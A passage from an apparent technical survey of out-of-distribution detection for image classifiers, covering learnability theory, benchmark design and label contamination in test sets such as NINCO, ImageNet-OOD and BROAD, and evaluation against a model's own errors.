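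Scoring by distance from 0 is equivalent here to flagging low ID density, and a density threshold also relies on a guess about the outliers. If the outlier density $q(x)$ is the same everywhere, ranking by $q(x)/p(x)$ is the same as ranking by low ID density $p(x)$. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that scoring by density is equivalent to training an ideal classifier to separate ID inputs from uniform noise. For images, uniform noise looks like television static, and they doubt that learning to tell some classes of photograph from static helps a detector much with other classes. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defends density by showing that it is optimal in any representation where the outliers are uniform. This result is correct, but finding such a representation requires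 knowing something about the outliers.

A better model of the ID data can make a worse detector. Li and colleagues model the ID data as $N(\mu,1)$ and flag inputs with low density under the model. The true value, $\mu = 0$, gives an AUROC of 0.855 for outliers from $N(2,1)$. Lowering $\mu$ makes the model less accurate but raises the AUROC towards 0.921, which it matches to three decimal places by $\mu = -3$. The same change would ruin the detector for outliers from $N(-2,1)$.

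### What an algorithm can learn from ID data alone

In practice, nobody gives the developer $q$. One might still hope for an algorithm that learns from ID data and then copes with whatever outliers arrive. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when such an algorithm can exist. It receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled ID examples and picks a function $h$ from a fixed family $\mathcal{H}$, called the hypothesis space. The function gives each input one of the known classes or the label "OOD". A domain $D$ consists of an ID distribution, an outlier distribution and the share $\alpha$ of inputs that are outliers. The expected loss, or risk, is

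$$R_D(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_D^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_D^{\text{out}}(h)$$

OOD detection is learnable over a set of domains if some algorithm $A$ satisfies, for every domain in the set,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0 \text{ as } n \to \infty$$

With enough in-distribution data, the algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best function in the family, whatever the outliers are.

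Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this over the set of all domains if $|\phi \circ \mathcal{H}| > 1$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the family of functions the algorithm can choose from and $\phi$ merges the known classes into a single label, "ID". The condition requires only that two functions in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree about whether some input is OOD, so any family that offers a choice between detectors meets it.

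Suppose the family in the Gaussian example contains two functions, one that flags numbers above 1 and one that flags numbers below −1, and that half of all inputs are outliers. If the outliers come from $N(2,1)$, the first function makes errors on 16% of inputs and the second on 58%. If they come from $N(-2,1)$, the error rates swap. The training data come from $N(0,1)$ in both cases, so more training data would not help the algorithm choose between the functions.

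The framework also requires the algorithm to work for every value of $\alpha$. When ID inputs and outliers overlap, the best threshold depends on how common the outliers are, so even a single known pair of distributions can be unlearnable. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result without this requirement, using AUROC, which does not depend on $\alpha$. This result applies to any family of scores in which two rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders, as $x$ and $-x$ do.

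**Disjoint supports.** Overlap between the two sources causes some of this trouble, so the next step is to rule it out by assuming

$$\text{supp}(D_{\text{in}}) \cap \text{supp}(D_{\text{out}}) = \varnothing$$

Fang and colleagues prove that learning can still fail for families of functions that have a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input, and have no limit on how many inputs a function may accept. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way. A finite value guarantees learnability in ordinary two-class classification, but not in out-of-distribution detection.

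Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the result by removing the restrictions on the family. Their proof uses detectors that accept every number from 0 to 1 except one, a family whose VC dimension is 1. A finite sample can rule out some numbers as the exception, but infinitely many candidates remain. They also show that no learning rule has an expected risk below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on every domain with disjoint supports. If one input in ten is an outlier, that bound is 0.09, compared with a risk of 0.10 for a detector that flags nothing.

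**Assumptions that make learning possible.** Garov and Chaudhuri then look for further assumptions that help. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size suffices for every domain in the set, from non-uniform learnability, where the algorithm eventually succeeds but the number of examples it needs depends on the domain. All the rows below assume disjoint supports:

| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
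|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID support also has a known maximum diameter |
| ID or outlier density is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, under the same limit on diameter |
| ID support is convex, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| ID support is convex and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

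When the supports are more than $\tau$ apart, the algorithm can accept every input within $\tau$ of a training example. No outlier can be that close, and the accepted region covers more of the ID data as the training set grows.

Smoothness works in a similar way. Garov and Chaudhuri use Hölder continuity, which limits how fast a density can change between nearby points: $|f(x)-f(y)| \le C\lVert x-y\rVert^{\gamma}$. If the outlier density is zero at an ID point and can rise only slowly, few outliers lie close by.

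If the ID support is convex, it contains the convex hull of any sample from it, so the algorithm can safely accept every input in the hull. But the hull may contain very little of the ID probability. In Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample, nearly all the ID probability is on the edge of a circle and the rest is inside. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so it misses nearly all future ID inputs. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density rules this out, because the edge then has zero probability.

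### Whether worst-case theorems matter in practice

The impossibility theorems apply to detectors that must succeed on every domain in a set, including very contrived ones, and no developer faces all of these domains. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, or because typical samples are easier than the worst case. Fang and colleagues note that their theory permits learning when outliers are clearly separated from the ID data, as in many far-OOD tests. They leave open when detection is feasible for near-OOD inputs, which may overlap with ID inputs.

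This is a fair limit on the theorems, which don't show that any particular detector will fail. But the positive results require the developer to know $\tau$ or the degree of smoothness in advance, and the developer can't learn from ID data how close the outliers will come. Covering the ID data can also take too many examples. If the data fill a ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions, covering it takes at least $(R/\tau)^d$ balls of radius $\tau$, which is about a billion when $\tau$ is half of $R$ and $d$ is 30. Accepting only the convex hull of the training examples would probably work poorly too, since almost every new image falls outside it.

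The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee that a detector will work on all outliers, but we need experiments to learn how much success carries over between the kinds that occur in practice.

### Detectors that get to see the outliers

Li and colleagues measured how much a detector improves when it is trained on examples of the outliers it must detect. They used features from four networks trained on ImageNet and three OOD datasets: Textures, the nature photographs of iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which shows objects outside the 1,000 known classes. For each combination of network and dataset, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from both ID and OOD features, and tested it on held-out examples of both.

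Even the oracle could not fully separate the harder datasets. Its error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5% with the largest network Li and colleagues tried, which was trained on internet-scale data. They call the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any method that uses the same features. That is slightly too strong, because the oracle is linear and a non-linear classifier might separate features that it can't. Still, the oracle has an advantage over ordinary detectors, which get no OOD examples.

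They then gave the Mahalanobis detector a smaller advantage. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to compress the ID and OOD features together into 32, 64, 128 or 256 dimensions, and kept whichever number gave the highest AUROC. The detector measured distance as usual, but in directions chosen using the outliers. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle that better use of the features could close.

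Li and colleagues took the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD on one transformer and used them on Textures and iNaturalist as well. Detection improved on ImageNet-OOD but became significantly worse on the other two datasets. As in the Gaussian example, but in many dimensions, a direction that separates one set of outliers from the ID data may only add noise for another.

**Adding an "other" class.** A more direct approach is to train the classifier with an extra class for everything else. Bitterwolf and colleagues show what an ideal classifier of this kind learns. The probability it assigns to the known classes together is

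$$\Pr(\text{ID} \mid x) = \frac{p(x)\,(1-\alpha)}{p(x)\,(1-\alpha) + q_{\text{train}}(x)\,\alpha}$$

where $q_{\text{train}}$ is the density of the outliers used in training and $\alpha$ is their share of the training data. This probability falls as $q_{\text{train}}(x)/p(x)$ rises, so it ranks inputs perfectly if the test outliers come from the same source.

Li and colleagues tested what happens when the outliers used in training differ from those the network meets later. They trained a network on two classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". They then tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. The experiment was close to a worst case because it used only two "other" classes, and a developer would normally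 use far more variety.

Training on varied outliers does help detectors recognize some new kinds. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced outlier exposure, in which developers train a classifier to give uncertain answers on a large collection of outliers. When Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 network, detection improved on most of their test sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the natural photographs used as training outliers. The network also became more than 10% less accurate on known classes with a changed appearance, which matters to developers who want the system to keep working in those conditions. Developers can also generate training outliers, but the result still depends on how closely these resemble the real ones.

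### Testing on outliers that played no part in the design

If a detector can learn the peculiarities of one outlier set, a test on that same set will flatter it. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed an early remedy called OD-test, which uses three datasets. For a detector based on maximum softmax probability, the procedure is:

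1. Train the classifier on the ID dataset.
2. Choose the threshold that best separates held-out ID images from a first outlier dataset.
3. Measure accuracy on fresh ID images and a second outlier dataset, in equal numbers, so that guessing scores 50%.
4. Repeat with every compatible combination of datasets and average the results.

Shafaei and colleagues ran each method on 308 combinations of three datasets and, for comparison, on 46 ordinary pairs. The clearest result came from a plain binary classifier trained to separate ID images from the first outlier set. It was nearly perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third. In general, the two-dataset test most overstated the performance of the methods with the most freedom to adapt to the first outlier set. Even the best method overall, ODIN, averaged below 80%. It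 adjusts the softmax and slightly alters each input before scoring it.

OD-test is a clear improvement because it penalises detectors that have only memorised what one outlier set looks like. But its average score only measures transfer among the datasets that Shafaei and colleagues chose, most of which contain small images of digits, letters, clothes and everyday objects. The separation between tuning and test outliers can also be weaker than it appears. For instance, OpenOOD v1.5 tunes and tests detectors on different categories of the same collection, Tiny ImageNet.

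A developer might care more about choosing the best detector than about its exact miss rate, and rankings could be more stable than miss rates. The evidence is mixed. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods by how well they detected near-OOD and far-OOD images. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 0.74 with photographs of faces, where 1 means identical order. For those methods, rank on one group of outliers was a good guide to rank on the other.

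*No True State-of-the-Art?* reports less agreement. Across 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, none of the four methods tested beat another on every pair. Tajwar and colleagues also built two small two-dimensional examples to show how a ranking can reverse. In the first, the outliers lie far from all the training data and from the boundary between the classes. The classifier is more confident about them than about ID points, so maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0, while distance to the nearest training point has one of 1. In the second, the outliers lie close to the boundary, near a few stray ID points, and the AUROC is 1 for softmax probability and 0.325 for distance.

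The density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ also changes when the ID data change, even if the outliers stay the same. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on models that match images to written class names. They used 17 ID datasets and tested many of them against a shared set of outliers. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one ID dataset. On a dataset of bird species, a score based on the largest logit missed 2% of outliers, while a softmax-based score missed 23%. The useful signal there was the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. On ImageNet, the softmax-based score did better. De la Jara and colleagues advise developers to retest their detectors whenever the ID data or the underlying model changes.

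## Test sets with wrong or conflicting labels

Before labeling a second dataset OOD, testers usually compare class names and drop any class that also appears in the ID dataset. This is hard to do well for ImageNet because its 1,000 classes cover much of what people photograph.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked through 400 random images from each of eleven datasets that researchers use as OOD tests for ImageNet. They counted an image as OOD only if it showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. In three of the datasets, more than half of the images failed this check. The table gives their results for seven of the eleven:

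| Dataset | What it contains | Images with ID content |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Living things | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | Classes from a larger version of ImageNet | 41.6% |
| Textures | Objects with distinctive patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | Images that had fooled an earlier classifier | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs that people had labelled OOD | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist Plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

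These percentages leave out images that were too unclear to judge. Places had the most, at 6.7% of its sample, but even if all the unclear images were OOD, 55.5% of the sample would have ID content. Because the sample had only 400 images, the figure for Places could also be off by about five percentage points either way.

### Overlapping classes and incidental objects

Some OOD test sets contain ID content because their classes overlap with the ID classes. The Places test set has 50 kinds of scene that its compilers believed were absent from ImageNet. One is "hayfield", but ImageNet has a class for hay. Another is "underwater", which mostly shows coral reefs and scuba divers, both of which are ImageNet classes.

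Comparing names more carefully would catch these cases, but not objects that happen to be in the picture. A photograph labelled "table knife" may also show a plate, and Textures images labelled "striped" often show a zebra. ImageNet has classes for plates and zebras. Another team had already removed four overlapping classes from Textures, including "honeycombed", yet 20.0% of the images in the reduced version still had ID content.

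Whether the knife photograph is mislabelled depends on the classifier's job. An ImageNet classifier gives each image one label, and "plate" correctly describes something in this image, so Bitterwolf and colleagues don't count accepting the image as an error. A robot that has to identify the object nearest its gripper would need a different rule, because answering "plate" could be harmful.

### Why a better classifier can score worse

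One supposedly OOD photograph shows a flying fox, a kind of large bat, with oranges in the background. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave it to two classifiers, with a detector that accepted as in-distribution any image whose top probability was at least 38%. The stronger classifier, a vision transformer, correctly recognised the oranges with enough confidence to pass the threshold, so the test recorded a miss. The weaker one, a ResNet-50, wrongly labelled the image "squirrel monkey", but with a probability below the threshold, so the test recorded a successful detection.

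To see how much this matters, suppose that a share $p$ of the test set has ID content. Let $a$ be the share of those images that the detector accepts, and $m$ its miss rate on the images that really are OOD. The test then reports a miss rate of

$$M = p\,a + (1-p)\,m$$

A perfect detector has $m = 0$. If its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, including those hidden in the OOD set, then $a = 0.95$ and

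$$M = 0.95\,p$$

A perfect detector would appear to miss about 56.5% (0.95 × 0.595) of the OOD images in Places, 54% in Species, 24% in Textures and 2% in iNaturalist Plants.

Contamination also limits the AUROC a detector can reach. If the hidden ID images have the same distribution of scores as ordinary ID images, a hidden image is equally likely to rank above or below an ordinary one. A perfect detector then has an AUROC of $1 - p/2$, or about 0.70 on Places.

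The formula for $M$ also shows how the ranking of two detectors can reverse. Suppose a weak detector misses 30% of the truly OOD images in Places and accepts 60% of the images with ID content, because it often overlooks a known object in the background. A better detector misses only 10% of the truly OOD images and accepts 90% of those with ID content. The test would report a miss rate of about 48% for the weak detector and 58% for the better one.

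Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect of contamination by removing the contaminated images and retesting a vision transformer. On Species, the miss rate fell by 25.6 percentage points with maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. Contamination had therefore made the advantage of Mahalanobis distance over maximum softmax probability look about 7 points smaller than it was. More than 85% of one strong detector's apparent misses on Species were images with ID content.

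Some current benchmarks still include contaminated sets. OpenOOD v1.5 tests near-OOD detection for ImageNet on two sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a clean set after their audit. If 41.6% of SSB-hard has ID content, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of about 0.79 on SSB-hard and about 0.90 averaged over both sets. Contamination may differ slightly in OpenOOD's version of SSB-hard, which has 980 classes instead of 1,000. The best near-OOD result that Zhang and colleagues report for ImageNet is 0.82, which may be closer to the achievable maximum than a maximum of 1 would suggest.

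### How NINCO was built

NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") contains 5,879 images in 64 classes, along with a separate group of simple synthetic tests. Thirty-five of the classes come from Species. The rest, which include pictures of food and the insides of nursing homes, come from other datasets and websites.

Bitterwolf and colleagues first checked whether each class was OOD as a whole, using Wikipedia, species taxonomies and WordNet, a dictionary that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy and supplies ImageNet's class names. They then inspected every image in the remaining classes themselves, rather than hiring annotators, and removed any in which an ID object was even partly visible. Because 1,000 classes are hard to keep in mind, they displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions beside each image. They argue that software could not have done all of this cleaning, because a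 program able to clean a difficult test set would already be able to separate the ID and OOD images that the set is meant to test detectors on.

This procedure still required many judgements. ImageNet's orangutan class lists several names, including *Pongo pygmaeus*, which refers only to the Bornean species, and "orangutan", which also covers the Sumatran one. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore ruled that a Sumatran orangutan could not be OOD. They did allow the northern elephant seal, which, unlike ImageNet's sea lions, has no external ears. They generally trusted experts' species labels for the iNaturalist photographs. They left out any image they weren't sure about, so NINCO lacks the borderline cases that a detector would encounter in real use. The vision transformer's predictions may also have made reviewers more likely to notice objects that the model recognised than ones it missed.

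Choosing the classes also took judgement, since nobody can draw a random sample of everything a model might be given. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for variety and difficulty. Their best detector, which used Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer, missed 27.5% of images on average across the 64 classes. But it missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which they confuse with bagels. A different selection of classes could therefore have produced a very different average.

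On the older test sets, ViM, a score that combines features and logits, had done best with the same vision transformer. On NINCO, Mahalanobis distance came first, and a variant of it rose from sixth place to second. Cleaner labels may explain part of this change, but NINCO also contains different classes from the older test sets.

### ImageNet-OOD and differences between sources

Even when the labels are correct, a detector can score well by responding to differences other than class. NINCO's images mostly come from different sources than ImageNet's, so they may also differ in style or framing, a kind of covariate shift. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, criticise NINCO and OpenImage-O for this reason. They built a test set of 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ImageNet-21K's makers collected all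 its images in the same way, which should keep covariate shift small.

The larger collection made class overlap a bigger problem. Yang and colleagues removed every class that WordNet lists as broader or narrower than a known class, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed all living things, because WordNet classifies them inconsistently. For instance, the class "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but WordNet doesn't link "herbivore" to cattle.

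A classifier may also learn broader categories than its labels suggest, so a network trained to separate dogs from vehicles may learn to recognize animals in general, including cats. Yang and colleagues used the WordNet hierarchy to find and exclude such cases.

They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people could tell apart from ImageNet's by sight. This ruled out violas, which look like violins, and aqualungs, which nearly always appear on a scuba diver. Finally, they spent six hours looking for mislabelled images. A single reviewer would have had less than a second per image, so the check was probably less thorough than NINCO's.

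ImageNet-OOD differs greatly from NINCO, although both teams tried to exclude the same 1,000 ID classes. At least 35 of NINCO's 64 classes are living things, and ImageNet-OOD has no such classes.

Yang and colleagues checked whether test images differed from ImageNet in appearance by running detectors on five networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing about ImageNet, so a detector using them should do no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5. The AUROC was around 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD. It was above 0.5 on blurred ImageNet pictures and below 0.5 on noisy ones, which shows that blur and noise can affect the scores even without training.

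They then compared detectors on trained networks. These are some of their AUROC results, averaged over 13 networks:

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 |

ASH-B sets small feature values to zero before calculating a score. It beat maximum softmax probability by 5.5 percentage points on OpenImage-O but trailed it by 0.3 points on ImageNet-OOD. Contamination can't explain much of this change, since only 4.9% of OpenImage-O has in-distribution content. Yang and colleagues conclude that the newer methods respond more to changes in appearance than to new classes.

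Their experiment with a photograph of an ostrich is consistent with this explanation. Before they zoomed in on the bird, three newer detectors rated the photograph as more normal than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. Afterwards, two of them rated it as more normal than only about 61% of the set, although the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence. But this is a single image, and the two test sets also differ in their classes, so appearance may not explain the whole change in the table.

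### When benchmarks give the same image opposite labels

Zhang and colleagues count a blurry image of a dog as ID, and they apply this rule in what they call "full-spectrum" tests. They keep the OOD images from a standard test and add three groups of images of known classes to the ID side: corrupted images, images in other styles such as drawings, and photographs from a later attempt to recreate ImageNet's test set.

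*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite approach in its benchmark, BROAD, which labels images of known classes as OOD if they have severe blur, noise, snow or a change in brightness. Both benchmarks take their corrupted images from ImageNet-C. A detector that flags a blurred image of a known class would be correct in BROAD but raise a false alarm in a full-spectrum test.

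Each rule has a reasonable justification. Zhang and colleagues point out that flagging a blurred dog may discard a correct answer. Guille-Escuret and colleagues reply that raising a warning may be easier for a system than classifying a badly damaged image correctly. The choice depends partly on how accurately the classifier labels such images. In the full-spectrum ImageNet test, its accuracy was 76% on the original images but 54% on the enlarged ID set, so it misclassified nearly half of the images that the detector was supposed to accept.

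The labelling rule can also change which detector looks best. Zhang and colleagues used the same ResNet-50 classifier and near-OOD images in both versions of their ImageNet test. Maximum softmax probability went from first to last among these three methods:

| Score | Standard AUROC | Full-spectrum AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.608 |
| SHE, which compares features with stored training patterns | 0.738 | 0.612 |
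| GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients | 0.730 | 0.627 |

The proportion of corrupted images also matters. AUROC is an average over pairs of one ID and one OOD image, so the AUROC for a mixed ID set is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts. In Yang and colleagues' results, ViM and maximum softmax probability both score 0.798 with ordinary ImageNet images as ID and ImageNet-OOD images as OOD. With corrupted images as ID, ViM scores 0.464 and maximum softmax probability 0.555. If half of the ID images were corrupted, the overall scores would be 0.631 and 0.677. ViM would then clearly lose, by a margin that depends on the proportion of corrupted images the tester included.

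BROAD also includes photographs that show two known classes together, such as a dog beside a cat. Guille-Escuret and colleagues count them as OOD because neither label alone is correct. Under the rule for NINCO, the same photograph could not be OOD, because it contains ID objects. They selected 2,000 such images in which both classes take up a substantial area. A similar set with only one known class per image gave results close to chance, so the combination of classes was probably what detectors responded to. On a vision transformer, three of the methods they tested had these AUROCs:

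| Score | New classes | Corrupted images | Two known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 0.958 | 0.798 | 0.685 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.906 | 0.786 | 0.719 |
| Mahalanobis distance, averaged over all layers | 0.892 | 0.956 | 0.261 |

Of all the methods tested, the last did best on corrupted images and worst on images containing two known classes, which it usually rated as more normal than ordinary images.

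A method can still do well on several kinds of shift. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared 21 methods on OpenOOD and BROAD in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Only their own method, which reshapes a network's features before scoring them, ranked in the top three for every dataset and network. But they treat changes in appearance as something to detect, so a high rank at detecting corrupted images may be a disadvantage for a developer who wants the system to accept blurred dogs.

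### What "unseen" means for models trained on web-scale data

A tester can look up which classes were in the training data of a classifier trained only on ImageNet. This is much harder for a model such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with text on a vast collection of examples. A user can give CLIP a list of class names, and it picks the best match without further training. A class that isn't on the list may still have appeared many times in the training data. Zhang and colleagues normally train their classifiers only on ID images, but make an exception for CLIP and similar models.

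Bitterwolf and colleagues tested whether earlier exposure to a class affects its detection, using networks first trained on ImageNet-21K and then adapted to the usual 1,000 classes. They used the published list of ImageNet-21K's 21,843 classes to check which NINCO classes overlapped with it. The extra training did not help noticeably more with the overlapping classes than with the others.

A detector can fail to flag a class as out-of-distribution even when its network was trained on that class earlier, as happened with the Galápagos fur seals. ImageNet-21K has a fur seal class, and a vision transformer using the full ImageNet-21K class list identified 92% of the seals correctly. The detector that missed 98% of them also used a vision transformer first trained on ImageNet-21K, but that network was then adapted to a class list that included sea lions and not fur seals.

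One solution is to define OOD by the current task instead of the training data. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call an image OOD for CLIP if its true class is not on the task's list. They took two small groups of ImageNet classes, ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, and used each in turn as the ID set, with the other as the OOD set. The same photograph changed from ID to OOD when the list changed, although CLIP stayed the same. Their detector, which compares the largest logit with the other large ones, missed 3.8% of OOD images when ImageNet-10 was the ID set and 14.0% when ImageNet-20 was.

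This definition lets testers label images without knowing what CLIP was trained on. But the resulting miss rate covers classes missing from a list, so a developer can't use it to judge how the model handles things missing from its training data. In another test, Liang and colleagues depart from the definition by counting drawings and other unusual images of listed classes as OOD. One of their main test sets is ImageNet-O, on which even a perfect detector would appear to miss about 19% of images if the audit's contamination estimate is right.

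*OODBench* takes a different approach, based on how well models have learned to recognise an object in a particular image. Its inputs come from existing datasets of everyday photographs and street scenes, in which people have already labelled the objects. The selection works as follows:

1. CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, score how well an object's name matches the image.
2. A model marks the object as a candidate if the score is below 0.05 or if the name of another object scores higher.
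3. Objects marked by both models go into a hard group, and those marked by only one go into a simpler group.
4. People inspect a sample to check that the objects are either marginal to the scene or unusual in form.

A car can therefore be OOD in one photograph and ID in another. The benchmark asks models whether an image contains a given object, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered 92% of the ID questions correctly, compared with 73% of those in the simpler OOD group and 65% of those in the harder one.

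To test whether models had already seen similar inputs, *OODBench* applied the same selection rules to the training collections of open models and looked for matching image–text pairs. For 49 of 50 models, it estimated with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the pairs matched. It couldn't search the training data of closed models such as GPT-4o, so it used the drop in accuracy as evidence that the inputs were OOD.

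That drop is weak evidence, because a familiar object can also be hard to recognise if it is small or partly hidden. The selection procedure makes the problem worse by picking objects that two models already match poorly with their names. *OODBench* also tried selecting inputs with one to four models, and settled on two partly because the tested models generally did worst on the resulting questions. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of which inputs are difficult for these models than of what was missing from their training data.

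## Testing whether the detector catches the model's errors

A blurred photograph of a dog may count as ID in one benchmark and OOD in another, but a given classifier either labels it correctly or doesn't. Guérin and colleagues therefore propose testing whether the detector flags the inputs that the model gets wrong, regardless of whether they are OOD. They call these inputs out-of-model-scope (OMS).

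They argue that OOD detection was only ever a proxy for catching the model's errors. Developers want to stop wrong answers from reaching the rest of the system, and detecting OOD inputs looked like a reasonable way to do that because networks tend to do worse away from their training data. If testers can measure how well a detector catches errors, they don't need the proxy. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, make much the same proposal. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices*, complain that most papers on OOD detection give catching a classifier's failures as their goal but report tests of something else.

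### Model scope

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of possible inputs, $f(x)$ the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer. Guérin and colleagues define the model's scope as

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect detector flags every input outside $\mathcal{D}_f$ and accepts the rest. An OOD test instead uses $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$, which contains the inputs from the training source and doesn't depend on $f$.

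The set of OOD inputs can differ from the set of inputs the model gets wrong, because the model handles some OOD inputs correctly. A detector that flags these inputs discards correct answers, which engineers call a loss of availability. This can't happen with inputs from new classes, because the model always gets them wrong.

The more dangerous mismatch occurs when the model gets an ID input wrong. An OOD test counts the detector as correct if it accepts that input. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that such errors occur even in the training data. The ResNet-34 that Guérin and colleagues used misclassifies 127 of its 50,000 training images.

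The accuracy figures from their brightness series show how much a perfect OOD detector can miss. Suppose a tester mixes 1,000 original CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 images at brightness factor 3 and counts all the brightened ones as OOD:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, all accepted | 937 | 63 |
| Brightened images, all flagged | 552 | 448 |

As an OOD detector, it has a miss rate and a false alarm rate of zero. But it flags only 448 of the model's 511 errors, an *error recall* of 88%. Of the 1,000 images it flags, only 448 are errors, an *error precision* of 45%.

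### The experiment with 54 scenarios

Guérin and colleagues tested how often this happens on standard datasets. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house numbers, as ID data, and paired each with nine OOD sets:

- three datasets with new classes
- three altered copies of the ID test images, made by brightening, blurring and pixelating them
- three adversarial copies, in which an algorithm had made small changes designed to fool the network.

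That makes 27 OOD sets. With two network architectures, a DenseNet and a ResNet, there were 54 scenarios.

They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by reading the ID and OOD labels directly. On new classes, its median error recall was below 0.93, so in most of these scenarios it missed more than 7% of the model's errors. Its recall was even lower on the altered and adversarial images. Error precision was always 1 for new classes but substantially lower for the other two kinds of images, because the networks still classified many of them correctly.

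They then compared six real detectors: maximum softmax probability and energy, each with and without ReAct; Mahalanobis distance; and Outside-the-Box. ReAct clips unusually large feature values before the detector calculates a score. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the feature values seen in training and flags anything outside them. For each pair, they tested statistically whether one detector did consistently better across the 54 scenarios.

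Outside-the-Box had the highest recall when the target was model errors, but not when it was OOD inputs. ReAct's benefit was also clearest when the target was model errors. Every detector except Outside-the-Box ran at the threshold that gave its best balance of precision and recall, so the comparison uses settings that a developer might not find in practice.

If a detector is meant to flag the model's errors, its examples of normal inputs shouldn't include training images that the model gets wrong. Removing these images raised the average error recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at about 0.68.

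### How a detector can gain on one target and lose on the other

Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, traced one such reversal to its cause. They scored the same detectors on the same images, first with new classes as the target and then with model errors, which include both new classes and misclassified ImageNet images. These are the AUROCs, averaged over 13 networks:

| Score | Target: new classes | Target: model errors |
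|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Largest logit | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| ASH-B | 0.795 | 0.810 |

The largest logit is better than maximum softmax probability at detecting new classes but worse at detecting the model's errors. Yang and colleagues found that the two scores ranked the new-class images almost identically, but the largest logit gave misclassified ImageNet images more normal scores. This helps in a new-class test, where those images count as in-distribution, but a developer worried about errors would want them to have less normal scores.

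Misclassified ID images also make the usual threshold more lenient, because they tend to get abnormal scores and the detector must accept 95% of all ID images. Averly and Chao instead required detectors to accept 95% of the *correctly classified* ID images. With a ResNet-50 and eight new-class datasets, this stricter threshold lowered the average miss rate of all five detectors they tested. Maximum softmax probability improved most and caught up with the more advanced methods.

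Jaeger and colleagues also found that no method beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. Some earlier comparisons may have understated the baseline because of rounding. With 32-bit numbers, a vision transformer's top probability on CIFAR-10 often rounded to exactly 1, which left those images tied. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949.

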